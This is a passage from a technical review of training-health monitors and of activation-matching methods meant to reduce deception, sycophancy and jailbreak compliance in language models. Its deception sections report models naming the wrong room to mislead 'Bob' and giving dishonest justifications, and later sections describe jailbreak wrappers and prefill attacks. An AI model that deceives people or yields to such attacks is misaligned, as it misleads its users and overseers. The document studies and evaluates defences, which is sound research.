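A monitor that raises an alarm only when rank falls will miss damage from repeated examples. In Wang's second experiment, such an alarm based on centred RankMe never went off for that damage. Wang therefore tested a monitor that responds to both rises and falls in five measures: centred RankMe, effective rank, the number of directions that hold 95 percent of the variance, the average cosine similarity, and how unevenly the variance is distributed.

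The monitor took a measurement every 10 updates and accumulated small deviations. For a measurement x, it first calculated z = (x − μ)/σ, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ from healthy runs. It then updated two sums,

S⁺ ← max(0, S⁺ + z − 0.5) and S⁻ ← max(0, S⁻ − z − 0.5),

and raised an alarm when either one exceeded a threshold. Wang set μ, σ and the thresholds using the healthy runs of two seeds and tested the monitor on the third. Rotating the seeds gave nine tests, three for each kind of damage. For comparison, a simpler alarm went off when the held-out loss exceeded its healthy mean by three standard deviations.

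| Damage | First alarm from activations (updates) | First alarm from loss (updates) | Timing of the activation alarm, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10 to 20 | 10 | Same time, 10 later, 10 later |
| Eight repeated examples | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 | 10 earlier, 10 later, same time |
| Mathematics | 20 to 60 | 10 | 10 later, 20 later, 50 later |

The monitor detected all the damage, but it did so earlier than the loss in only one of nine tests, and by a single measurement. The comparison matters because language models, unlike self-supervised image encoders, have an informative loss. It also needs no labels, since the next word in the text is the correct answer.

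The monitor also raised a false alarm on the healthy run of all three held-out seeds, after 60, 460 and 450 updates. The loss alarm raised none. Centred RankMe differs more between healthy seeds than it varies over time within each one. It was about 814.2 for one seed and 813.0 for the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Every measurement of the first seed therefore has a z of about 2.4 and adds 1.9 to the sum, which would cross a threshold of 12 at the seventh measurement, after about 70 updates.

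Measuring each run relative to its own value at 300 updates helped a little, but false alarms remained for two of the three seeds, and the monitor no longer beat the loss in any test. Wang tried this correction after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new runs.

More measures also mean more chances for a false alarm. Five measures, each tested in two directions, make ten tests. Limiting each test's false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent guarantees a total rate of at most 5 percent. Two healthy runs cannot establish that a threshold meets this limit, because a false alarm with a true rate of 0.5 percent occurs on average once in 200 runs. In a simulation with 12 independent measures, thresholds that produced no false alarm on two healthy series produced one on 98.5 percent of new series.

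An alarm can also signal a trade-off rather than a failure. In the runs on mathematics, loss on new mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while loss on general instructions rose from 2.58 to 2.98. Whether to stop such a run depends on which ability matters more.

The direction of the first alarm distinguished damage from repeated examples, where centred RankMe rose, from the other two kinds of damage, where it fell first. In the mathematics runs, centred RankMe later rose above its starting value, so the direction of change also depends on when it is measured.

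### Restoring rank after a collapse

VICReg's penalties prevent image encoders from collapsing, so a similar penalty might repair a language model that has already collapsed. Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested this on small transformers with 9 to 11 million parameters in *Force without transmission*. They collapsed the models by weakening the skip connection, which carries the residual stream from block to block. Without it, attention keeps averaging the tokens until their activations vary along a single direction.

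In one experiment, the skip connection was multiplied by a factor α that was lowered from 1 to 0.02 during training. The stable rank of the last block fell from a healthy value of nearly 8 to below 1.5. The loss rose to about 7.6, close to that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. The untreated networks didn't recover in 4,000 further updates.

Hofmann and Mäder then added penalties for low rank to the loss. With Q = √(stable rank − 1), the two main ones were

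1 − Q²/(*d* − 1) and max(0, s₀ − Q),

where *d* is the width and s₀ is the healthy value of Q. The gradient of the first penalty fades as Q approaches zero, much like the gradient of the variance in an image encoder. The second keeps pushing at full strength, for the same reason that VICReg uses the standard deviation.

Neither penalty restored the rank in any of the eight collapsed networks, even at four times the strength. A penalty on the cosine similarity between tokens also failed, as did a repetition with ten new networks. The second penalty's gradient was about 9 percent as large as that of the ordinary loss, or 31 percent at four times the strength, so weakness does not explain its failure.

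To make the tokens distinct again, training had to change the query and key weights, which determine where each token attends. But when all tokens look alike, attending to a different one makes no difference, so these weights receive almost no gradient. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, their gradient was below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. The penalty's own gradient was strong near the input but faded before the later blocks, where the collapse became complete.

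Gradually raising α back to 1 restored the rank in all 18 networks. When Hofmann and Mäder instead set α to 0.1 at once, only 7 of the 18 recovered, even though the collapse had begun at a lower α of 0.02 to 0.03. Delaying the repair slowed or prevented recovery.

Loss remained high after rank recovered. All 42 networks whose rank recovered after the skip connection was restored had a loss 0.21 to 0.56 above that of healthy networks at the same point in training. In another test, 200 updates at 16 times the learning rate reduced the rank of eight networks. All eight regained it without treatment, but their loss stayed 0.86 to 1.04 too high. Lost training time may account for part of these gaps, but tracking rank alone would not have revealed them.

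These results show that a penalty that prevents collapse may be unable to reverse it. They don't rule out repair through the loss in general, since Hofmann and Mäder caused the collapse artificially in very small networks.

### What to report with a rank reading

A low rank should be compared with the rank of healthy runs at the same stage of training. In 24 of Hofmann and Mäder's 26 healthy control runs, the stable rank dropped below their collapse threshold within the first 160 updates and then recovered. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, found the same pattern in some of 4,084 small networks trained on artificial tasks. Of the networks whose rank collapsed and recovered, 83 percent reached a very low training loss, compared with 35 percent of those whose rank stayed high and 0.9 percent of those whose rank stayed at one. The recovered group contains only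 187 networks, and nobody can tell that a network belongs to it until the rank has recovered.

A high rank can also be misleading, and not only because of repeated examples. In *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a failure in which tokens stop exchanging information. They measure the rank of the matrix that mixes tokens in a layer, not the rank of the activations. If every token attended only to itself, this matrix would have full rank, but no token would receive any context.

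A useful report of rank gives the formula, the layer, the choice of tokens, and whether the calculation centres or rescales the activations. It also gives the total variance before rescaling, because no rank measure detects norm shrinkage. Several healthy runs with different seeds show how much rank varies by chance.

Held-out loss is a better measure than rank of whether a language model has been damaged, but rank can help find the cause. If the loss and centred RankMe both rise, repeated training data is worth checking first. If the loss rises while centred RankMe falls, too high a learning rate is a more likely cause. Both patterns come from a single model with 0.6 billion parameters, so they can guide an investigation but do not justify stopping a run automatically. If the loss is stable and the rank falls, probes and brief training on a new task can show whether the model has lost anything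 it still needs.

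## Reducing activation distance to change how language models behave, 2024 to 2026

Image researchers minimise activation distances to train encoders from scratch. Since 2024, safety researchers have also minimised them in trained language models, hoping to change one behaviour, such as deception, without affecting the rest. A trained model already separates its inputs, so complete collapse would quickly show in its answers, but shorter activations or the loss of a few directions in one layer might not.

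### How self-other overlap training works

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, define self-other overlap (SOO) as how similar a model's internal representations are when it reasons about itself and about others in similar contexts. They took the idea from neuroscience research, which found that extreme altruists show more overlap between their responses to their own and other people's distress, and that people with psychopathic traits show less. A model that represents another person much as it represents itself might be less likely to mislead that person.

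In the main test, the model shares a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one, which both Bob and the model want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model has to name a room. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deceptive.

The training never shows the model an honest answer. It works as follows.

1. Write pairs of unfinished prompts that differ only in who is acting. In one, "you" plan to steal an item and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the suggestion is for Bob.
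2. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of the attention block in one layer. This was layer 19 in Mistral 7B, layer 20 in Gemma 2 27B and layer 57 in CalmeRys 78B.
3. Compute the MSE between the two outputs, A_self and A_other.
4. Update the model to make the MSE smaller.

The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. Here the corrections apply to the weights that produce the queries and values in attention.

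A constant attention output would bring this loss to zero. The MSE is also symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish between making the model treat Bob as it treats itself and making it treat itself as it treats Bob. Carauleanu and colleagues want the first, because a model has no reason to deceive itself. But they don't say whether they held the self prompt's activation fixed during an update, and none of their tests measures which room the model would choose for itself.

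### Distances and deceptive answers

To see whether overlap had increased, Carauleanu and colleagues measured the MSE on 52 new prompts worded like the main test. They averaged it over all the MLP (feed-forward) layers, although training had minimised it at an attention output. They trained each model with five random seeds and tested each copy on 250 versions of the burglar scenario, with objects and rooms absent from training.

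The last column of the table gives the uniform shortening of all activations that would produce the same fall in MSE by itself.

| Model | Layers averaged | MSE before and after | Change in MSE | Deceptive answers before and after | Equivalent shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | MLP | 0.107 to 0.078 | −27% | 73.6% to 17.3% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 27B | MLP | 0.527 to 0.527 | 0% | 100% to 9.4% | None |
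| Gemma 2 27B | Attention | 11 to 7.67 | −30% | 100% to 9.4% | 16% |
| CalmeRys 78B | MLP | 0.593 to 0.315 | −47% | 100% to 2.7% | 27% |

The change in behaviour is large and consistent. Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect, leaving deceptive answers at 73.2 percent in Mistral and 100 percent in the other two.

Gemma almost stopped deceiving Bob while its average MLP distance stayed the same, so the behaviour can change without a lower average over the MLP layers. Distance may still have fallen in some layers and risen in others, and the standard deviation of 0.050 across seeds means that it typically rose or fell by about 10 percent in individual runs.

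Carauleanu and colleagues measured the attention layers because the MLP layers showed no change. The average distance in the attention layers fell by 30 percent, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the average includes the layer whose output distance training minimised. Distances are also about 20 times larger in the attention layers than in the MLP layers, so a few layers with large activations could dominate the average. A fairer test would have reported both kinds of layer for all three models and excluded the layer used in training.

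Across the three models, a larger fall in distance seems to go with a larger fall in deception only when Gemma's attention figure is compared with the other two models' MLP figures. With MLP figures for all three, Gemma has the smallest fall in distance but the second-largest fall in deception.

### A larger fall in distance from a different loss

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues presented an earlier version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* at a 2024 workshop. That version covers only Mistral 7B and uses a different loss. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's outputs for the self and other prompts, rather than a distance between activations. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

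| Loss used to train Mistral 7B | MSE between self and other | Deceptive answers, burglar | Deceptive answers, Treasure Hunt | Deceptive answers, Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between outputs | 0.107 to 0.048 | 95.2% to 15.9% | 98.4% to 57.8% | 100% to 94.6% |
| MSE at one attention output | 0.107 to 0.078 | 73.6% to 17.3% | 100% to 99.7% | 98.8% to 59.2% |

The size of the fall in activation distance did not determine how honest the model became. Training on outputs reduced the distance by 56 percent, twice as much as training on activations did, but the models ended up with nearly the same rate of deceptive answers on the burglar test. The comparison isn't exact, because the rate before training differs between the versions, even though they use the same model and wording.

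In two new scenarios, Treasure Hunt and Escape Room, Bob competes with the model for a treasure or a key. Each loss helped with one scenario and barely affected the other. The activation loss left Mistral deceptive in 99.7 percent of Treasure Hunt answers, so it did not make that model generally honest towards Bob.

The training transferred much better in the larger models. After training, Gemma answered deceptively 0 percent of the time in Treasure Hunt and 6.6 percent in Escape Room, while CalmeRys did so 0 percent and 0.5 percent of the time. In seven smaller variations, which changed Bob's name, the stated goal or the wording of the question, the average rate of deceptive answers fell from 57 to 12 percent in Mistral, from 98 to 10 percent in Gemma and from 100 to 1 percent in CalmeRys.

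The trained Mistral sometimes gave an honest recommendation with a dishonest explanation. In one example, it correctly directed Bob to the espresso machine in the dining room, but then said the plastic fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others". Carauleanu and colleagues describe some explanations as attempts to justify the honest answer afterwards. The training may therefore have changed which room the model names more than how it reasons about Bob.

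### Tests against collapse

Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that their method could erase useful distinctions between self and other, so they test for this with a scenario called Perspectives. The model finds an object in one room, Bob finds the same kind of object in another, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma answered every question correctly before and after training, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100 to 95.2 percent.

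This result is evidence against a complete merging of self and Bob, and against a fixed habit of naming the room that the model knows about. The test is fairly easy, though, because the prompt mentions Bob's room right beside his name. The models also had perfect scores before training, so the test can't show how much of a safety margin they lost.

MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored out of 10, tested the models' general ability. Mistral's score hardly changed, from 7.26 to 7.3, while Gemma's fell slightly from 8.81 to 8.4 and CalmeRys's from 8.96 to 8.5. A model whose whole residual stream had collapsed could not have scored so well.

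MT-Bench can't rule out collapse at the attention output that training targeted, because a model might lose little ability if just one of its many attention blocks added the same vector to the residual stream for every prompt.

An attention block averages information from the tokens it attends to. LoRA updates could change the queries so that every head attends almost entirely to the first token. The block's output would then be nearly the same for all prompts that start with that token, and the loss would be close to zero whatever the prompts were about. The published results don't show whether this happened.

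The rank of the LoRA update limits collapse somewhat. A rank-8 update, as used for Mistral, can change a weight matrix's output along at most eight directions, so it can't cancel the whole matrix on its own. But prompts as similar as the training pairs may differ mainly along a few directions, which the update could cancel. Updates in earlier layers can also make the block's inputs more alike.

### An extra loss term for small agents

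Carauleanu and colleagues protected against collapse more directly in a separate experiment with agents that move around a simulated space. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent doesn't. The blue agent earns a reward for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. Its network has two hidden layers of 64 coordinates each, and the loss is

MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline).

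The first term compares the blue agent's activations when the red agent is out of view with its activations after the researchers edit the observation to put the red agent in view. The second compares the velocity the blue agent chooses with the one the original deceptive agent would choose for the same observation. A network with constant activations would always choose the same velocity, so the second term would penalise it.

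The second term in the loss compares the agent's velocity with that of the deceptive agent it started from, and seems to use observations in which the red agent is out of view and there is nobody to deceive. If so, this term preserves how the agent behaves alone, and the first term makes it behave the same way when the red agent is in view. The loss would then push the agent towards its behaviour when alone, a direction that the language-model version lacks. After training, the agent behaved more like an honest agent than like the deceptive one.

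The language-model experiments had no such term. Carauleanu and colleagues relied on training a single layer with narrow prompts, and expect that larger experiments will include one.

The distance also helped tell deceptive agents from honest ones. Averaged over 100 to 500 episodes, it classified agents correctly 94 percent of the time, and with more episodes it was always correct. However, the honest agent was rewarded for reaching the goal and had no incentive to deceive, so its network could largely ignore the red agent's position. That alone would produce a small distance between its activations when it saw the red agent and when it didn't. An honest agent that needed to cooperate with the red agent might also have a large distance.

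### Measurements that could rule out shrinkage and collapse

Carauleanu and colleagues do not report how long the activations were before and after training. If Mistral's activations became 15 percent shorter, that would explain the whole fall in distance, as the table shows. The lengths would also show whether the attention block had partly stopped contributing to the residual stream.

They also give no distances between unrelated prompts, such as prompts about different items. Suppose these were 0.40 apart in Mistral before training and 0.29 afterwards. The distance ratio would be 0.27 both times, and training would have reduced all the distances by the same proportion. If unrelated prompts had stayed 0.40 apart, the ratio would have fallen to 0.20, and the change would be specific to self and other.

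The third missing measurement is a control trained on arbitrary pairs. Researchers could use the same loss, layer and number of updates, but replace the self prompts with prompts about Alice, so that training reduces the distance between the activations for Bob and Alice. If deception fell just as much, the overlap between self and other could not be the cause. Any training that disturbs layer 19 on prompts about stealing might make a model less likely to mislead a burglar. The honesty prompt can't replace this control because it doesn't change the model's weights.

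Carauleanu and colleagues name two further risks. A model might come to believe its own false statements, or it might become incoherent only on prompts like the training pairs. They suggest using rephrasings and translations of the pairs to reduce the second risk. This broader set would also make it harder for training to succeed through a quirk of one wording.

### Activation consistency training and its frozen target

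Activation consistency training (ACT) uses a target that stays fixed during training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to make models ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. These can cause sycophancy, where a model adopts a wrong answer because the user favours it, or jailbreaks, where a model complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse because the request is wrapped in, say, a role-play.

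Each training pair consists of a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which is the clean one with the misleading text added. The loss is the average over layers *l* and token positions *t* of

‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_init(clean)‖²,

where h is the residual-stream activation at that layer and position, θ stands for the current weights and init for the weights before training. The gradient flows only through the first activation, as with SimSiam's stop-gradient. Unlike SimSiam's targets, though, ACT's don't depend on the current weights.

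A constant activation therefore can't satisfy the loss. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the frozen activations for *n* clean prompts at one layer and position, with mean μ and total variance *T*. If the trained model gives the same activation c for every wrapped prompt, its average loss is

*T* + ‖c − μ‖²,

which is never below *T*. A perfect match has a loss of zero.

The four-input layer from earlier shows how the loss penalises other kinds of collapse. Its frozen activations are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so *T* is 4. The best constant output, (0, 0), has a loss of 4. Dividing every activation by 100 gives a loss of 0.99² × 4, or 3.92. Removing the second direction gives a loss of 2, the variance along it. A loss that compares two outputs of the same changing model would be 0 for a constant output and close to 0 for the shrunken layer.

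The loss can still miss some damage. Losing a direction that holds 0.1 percent of the variance adds at most 0.1 percent of *T* to the loss, however important that direction is. The protection also depends on the targets differing from one another. If every prompt ends with the same token, the frozen activations at that token may vary little in some layers, and a constant would then score nearly as well as matching each target. Finally, the loss covers only the training prompts.

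| Training method | What the loss compares | Target | Loss if the compared output is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOO with activations | One attention output on self and other prompts | The model being trained | 0 |
| SOO with outputs | Output probabilities on self and other prompts | The model being trained | 0 |
| SOO for small agents | Hidden activations, plus velocity | The agent being trained for activations, the original agent for velocity | Above 0 |
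| ACT | Residual stream on wrapped and clean prompts | The original model | Above 0 |

The frozen target includes the original model's mistakes. If the model already answers a clean prompt badly, ACT trains it to answer the wrapped prompt badly too. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the requests that the original model refused when they were asked directly.

### Patching before training

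Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to check whether matching activations would help. They inserted Gemma 2 2B's activations from the clean prompt into its run on the wrapped prompt, and stopped patching when the model started its answer. This simulates a model whose activation distance on the prompt is zero.

Patching every layer and token position raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49 to 86 percent. Patching only layer 20 raised it to 65 percent. Irpan and colleagues attributed the remaining 14 percent of cases under full patching to factual errors and to the model processing the user's opinion after patching had stopped.

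The patching result is a useful reference for training, which reached 64 percent on the same model and so achieved about two-fifths of the improvement from full patching. Researchers could run a similar test for SOO before changing any weights, by inserting the self prompt's attention output into the other prompt and seeing whether the model became honest.

Part of the gap between 64 and 86 percent may come from which tokens ACT trains on. Matching activations at all token positions made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues applied the loss only to the longest ending that the two prompts share. If the wrapped prompt is "I like answer A, but what do you think?" followed by the question, the loss covers only the question.

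They don't explain the instability. A likely reason is that the wrapper's words have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the loss would force their activations to match those of unrelated words or padding. The restriction also excludes the first token, where a massive activation could dominate the loss.

Because the loss averages raw squared differences over layers, layers with the largest activation norms still contribute most to it. Irpan and colleagues multiplied the loss by 0.0001 and noted that even small gradients from activations can greatly change a model's behaviour.

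### Better behaviour with a larger distance

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues had developed earlier. In BCT, the original model answers the clean prompt, and the model is trained to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. As in ACT, the target is frozen and differs between prompts, but the loss is computed on outputs, not activations.

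The table shows how often the models avoided sycophancy and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Avoids sycophancy: original | ACT | BCT | Jailbreak succeeds: original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
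| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy about equally, but BCT stops far more jailbreaks. It also makes models refuse more harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98 percent of one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before training, 95 percent after ACT and 73 percent after BCT.

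The models were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that a collapsed model would fail. After ACT training to reduce sycophancy, accuracy fell by about 2.5 points in Gemma 2 2B and Gemini 2.5 Flash and rose slightly in the other three models. So ACT did not cause a broad collapse, but MMLU would not detect the loss of a distinction that isn't needed to answer its questions.

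To find out whether the two methods do the same thing in different ways, Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B to be less sycophantic. ACT kept the activation distance low, as intended, but did not meaningfully reduce the BCT loss. BCT increased the activation distance.

Yet the two copies behaved almost equally well, avoiding sycophancy 73 and 74 percent of the time. The BCT model learned to ignore the user's opinion while its activations on the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, so anyone judging BCT by activation distance would have wrongly concluded that it was failing.

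The distance is a raw squared difference, so the rise could partly reflect longer activations, and Irpan and colleagues don't report activation lengths. Even so, the model behaved more consistently without a smaller raw distance. In the earlier SOO experiment, output training cut the activation distance by more than half, so training on outputs evidently doesn't always change the distance in the same direction.

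Using both losses didn't help. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time after training with BCT alone and 6.6 percent after training with both, averaged over two test sets. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's much larger gradient outweighed ACT's.

### What the 2026 comparison measures

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared ACT and BCT with two new methods. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) minimises the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity, between activations inside the feed-forward networks. Attention consistency training (AttCT) trains each attention head to distribute its attention the same way on both prompts. Both new methods compute the clean-prompt target with the model's LoRA corrections switched off, so the target stays fixed during training.

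The columns in their main results measure behaviour, not distance. The biased reasoning rate (BRR) is the probability that a model picks a wrong answer when the prompt suggests it, minus the probability that it picks that answer without the suggestion. If the two probabilities are 60 and 10 percent, the BRR is 0.5. The BRR ratio is the BRR after training divided by the BRR before, so 1 means no improvement and 0 means the suggestion no longer has any effect.

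Another attack is to write the first words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic yes. The prefill attack rate (PAR) is the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests under this attack, minus the rate without it.

| Method | BRR ratio, held-out questions | BRR ratio, MMLU | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| BCT | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| ACT | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
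| MLPCT | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.00, but only in combination with BCT |
| AttCT | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The BRR figures are averages over five models and the PAR figures over two.

A collapsed model that answered A to every question would have a perfect BRR of 0, because it would choose the suggested answer equally often with and without the suggestion. BRR therefore has to be reported with accuracy on ordinary questions. After ACT, MMLU accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its original value in all five models, so complete collapse can't explain the low BRR.

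On Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues had earlier found ACT and BCT about equally good at reducing sycophancy, whereas Gautam and colleagues report a BRR of 0.520 before training, 0.001 after ACT and 0.524 after BCT. Irpan and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each method separately. Gautam and colleagues gave every method one pass through the same 4,000 prompts, which may have been too little for BCT.

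Some figures in the paper contradict each other. The summary table lists the same jailbreak results for ACT as for BCT, but according to a more detailed table, nobody ran ACT on jailbreaks. The main text also reports that the rate of successful attacks on ClearHarm rose from 0.49 to 0.87 after one kind of BCT training, while the appendix reports the same rise as an increase in refusals. Neither set of numbers is usable until the researchers correct it.

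### The same distance under two names

Gautam and colleagues also tried several distances for MLPCT on Gemma 3 4B, which had a BRR of 0.532 before training. Cosine distance reduced the BRR to 0.070 and plain MSE reduced it to 0.164. Normalised MSE, which first rescales every activation to length 1, reduced it only to 0.358. They conclude that rescaling destroys useful differences in magnitude.

That explanation can't be right, because cosine distance ignores magnitude too. For activations of length 1, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so if the MSE averages over the *d* coordinates, it equals the cosine distance multiplied by 2/*d*. For a layer with thousands of coordinates, normalised MSE is thousands of times smaller, and its gradients may have been too weak to train the model properly. The scale of a distance can therefore determine whether training works, even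 though scaling doesn't change how pairs of activations are ranked.

### When the loss is small but behaviour doesn't improve

Every method that matches activations on the prompt misses prefill attacks. The attacker's words come after the prompt, and later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so the prompt's activations are the same with and without the attack. The distance between the two sets of activations is therefore zero before training starts, even in models that comply under attack.

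ACT therefore provided no useful training signal. The PAR fell from 52 to 50 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 36 to 80 percent in Gemma 3 27B. With 50 test prompts, chance is unlikely to have caused such a large rise, so training must have changed Gemma in a way that a loss of zero doesn't explain. BCT compares the model's predictions after the attacker's words, where the attack has its effect, and brought the PAR to zero in both models.

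Long conversations cause a different problem. Gautam and colleagues rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers up to 20 times in a row and had another model rate how frustrated Gemma's replies sounded. They widened ACT's comparison to include the latest answer and rejection so that it would have something to match, but most of that text has no counterpart in the clean prompt, which contains only the original question.

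ACT's loss still converged smoothly, but on one set of prompts the share of highly frustrated replies at the last turn rose from 62 to 90 percent, while BCT reduced it to zero. Some of the rise may not be due to ACT, since ordinary training on instructions also raised the share to 78 percent. Gautam and colleagues argue that many different activation patterns satisfy such a poorly defined target and that none of them in particular makes the model calm. They add that matching every coordinate equally may dilute the few directions that carry frustration.

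Training can also make a model ignore too much, a risk that Irpan and colleagues raise for both ACT and BCT. Gautam and colleagues tested this with prompts that supply facts about a historical or fictional person, which can lead a model to adopt that person's identity. MLPCT completely stopped a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters from doing so. But for 20 harmless figures, from Mozart to Rosa Parks, the average alignment rating of the model's answers fell from 90 to 60, and every figure received exactly 60. The answers had apparently stopped depending on which person the facts described. BCT stopped the adoption of identities just as completely and scored 100 for all 20 figures.

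### Comparing the direction of change

A distance gives the size of a change but not its direction. Gautam and colleagues therefore computed the average shift that each method causes in Gemma 3 4B's activations on 300 sycophancy prompts:

Δ = mean of h_trained(x) − h_original(x).

They included two kinds of control that the SOO experiments lack. A copy of the model trained on ordinary instructions shows the effect of fine-tuning in general, and a random vector with the same length as the real shifts shows the effect of any disturbance of that size.

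At the attention output of layer 13, the shifts from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 with one another. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. The shift from training on ordinary instructions was much less similar to these three shifts than they were to each other, so the three methods share more than the general effects of fine-tuning. BCT's shift was almost perpendicular to theirs at that layer, and in a deeper layer it pointed partly the opposite way, with similarities of −0.22 to −0.45.

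Gautam and colleagues also recorded each method's loss during training. Training with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT also reduced the losses of the other two, while training with BCT did not reduce these three losses to a similar degree. This agrees with Irpan and colleagues' finding that BCT changes behaviour without bringing activations together.

Patching shows that the shared shift affects the model's answers. Gautam and colleagues selected prompts on which the original model gave the suggested wrong answer and a trained model answered correctly. They then replaced one residual-stream activation at layer 26 of the original model with the corresponding activation from the ACT model, which corrected 78 percent of these answers. They also cancelled the shift in the residual stream, which removed its effect. This test is less informative because later layers receive their input only through the residual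 stream, so cancelling the shift there should remove the effect of almost any method.

The controls still do not show how much of the shift comes from matching the right prompts and how much comes from the loss itself. The instruction-trained copy was not trained to minimise a distance, and the random vector did not come from training. Training a copy with ACT's loss on mismatched pairs, such as a wrapped chemistry question and a clean history question, would help separate the two effects.

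## A worked check of four models with the same distance

Researchers can rule out many wrong explanations for a small distance by comparing the trained model's activations and answers with the original model's. The following invented example is small enough to work out by hand.

The example uses a layer of width three and four questions, each with a "self" version about the model and an "other" version about Bob. The first two coordinates of the activation identify the question, and the third is +1 for self and −1 for other. The two versions of a question differ only in the third coordinate, so their squared distance is 2² = 4 and their MSE is 4/3, or about 1.33.

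Four altered models reduce the squared distance within every pair to 0.04 and the MSE to 0.0133, a drop of 99 percent. The table gives their activations for the self versions. The other versions have the same first two coordinates and a negative third coordinate.

| Model | Change | Activations for the four self versions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | (2, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1), (0, −2, 1) |
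| A | Everything shrinks to a tenth | (0.2, 0, 0.1), (−0.2, 0, 0.1), (0, 0.2, 0.1), (0, −0.2, 0.1) |
| B | Only the third coordinate survives, at a tenth | (0, 0, 0.1) for all four |
| C | The second coordinate disappears, and the third shrinks | (2, 0, 0.1), (−2, 0, 0.1), (0, 0, 0.1), (0, 0, 0.1) |
| D | Only the third coordinate shrinks | (2, 0, 0.1), (−2, 0, 0.1), (0, 2, 0.1), (0, −2, 0.1) |

### Calculating the checks

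The distance ratio divides the distance within pairs by the distance between different questions. When only self versions are compared, each question in the base model is at a squared distance of 8 from two of the others and 16 from the third. The average is 32/3, or about 10.67, so the ratio is 4/10.67 = 0.375. The earlier formula compares the self version of one question with the other version of a different question, which adds 4 to the denominator and lowers the ratio to 0.273. The table below includes both forms because they differ for model B.

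The variances along the three coordinates are 2, 2 and 1 in the base model, so the participation ratio is 5²/(4 + 4 + 1) = 2.78. In model D, they are 2, 2 and 0.01, which gives 4.01²/8.0001 = 2.01.

All the models vary along the same three axes, so linear CKA equals the cosine similarity between their lists of variances. For the base model and D, that is (2 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.01)/(3 × 2.83) = 0.94.

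The permutation test checks whether the self and other versions of the same question are closer together than chance would predict. There are 24 ways to match four self versions with four other versions. The exact p-value is the share of these 24 pairings, including the correct one, with an average distance no larger than that of the correct pairing.

| Measure | Base | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
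| Squared distance within pairs | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total variance | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 4.01 |
| Distance ratio, same version | 0.375 | 0.375 | Undefined | 0.0075 | 0.00375 |
| Distance ratio, opposite versions | 0.273 | 0.273 | 1 | 0.0074 | 0.0037 |
| Participation ratio | 2.78 | 2.78 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| Linear CKA with the base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
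| Exact permutation p-value | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1 | 2/24 | 1/24 |

### Which check exposes which model

Model A has the same CKA, participation ratio and p-value as an untouched model. Its raw distance falls by 99 percent while its distance ratio stays at 0.375, which indicates that the whole layer has shrunk. Total variance also falls by 99 percent, which confirms the shrinkage.

Model B no longer separates the questions. Every pairing gives the same distance, so the p-value is 1. Its CKA with the base model is still 0.33 because both models separate self from other.

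Model C gives the last two questions identical activations, but it is easy to mistake for a success because its distance ratio is 50 times smaller than the base model's. The participation ratio drops to 1.01 and CKA to 0.67. The p-value doubles to 2/24 because swapping those two questions makes no difference.

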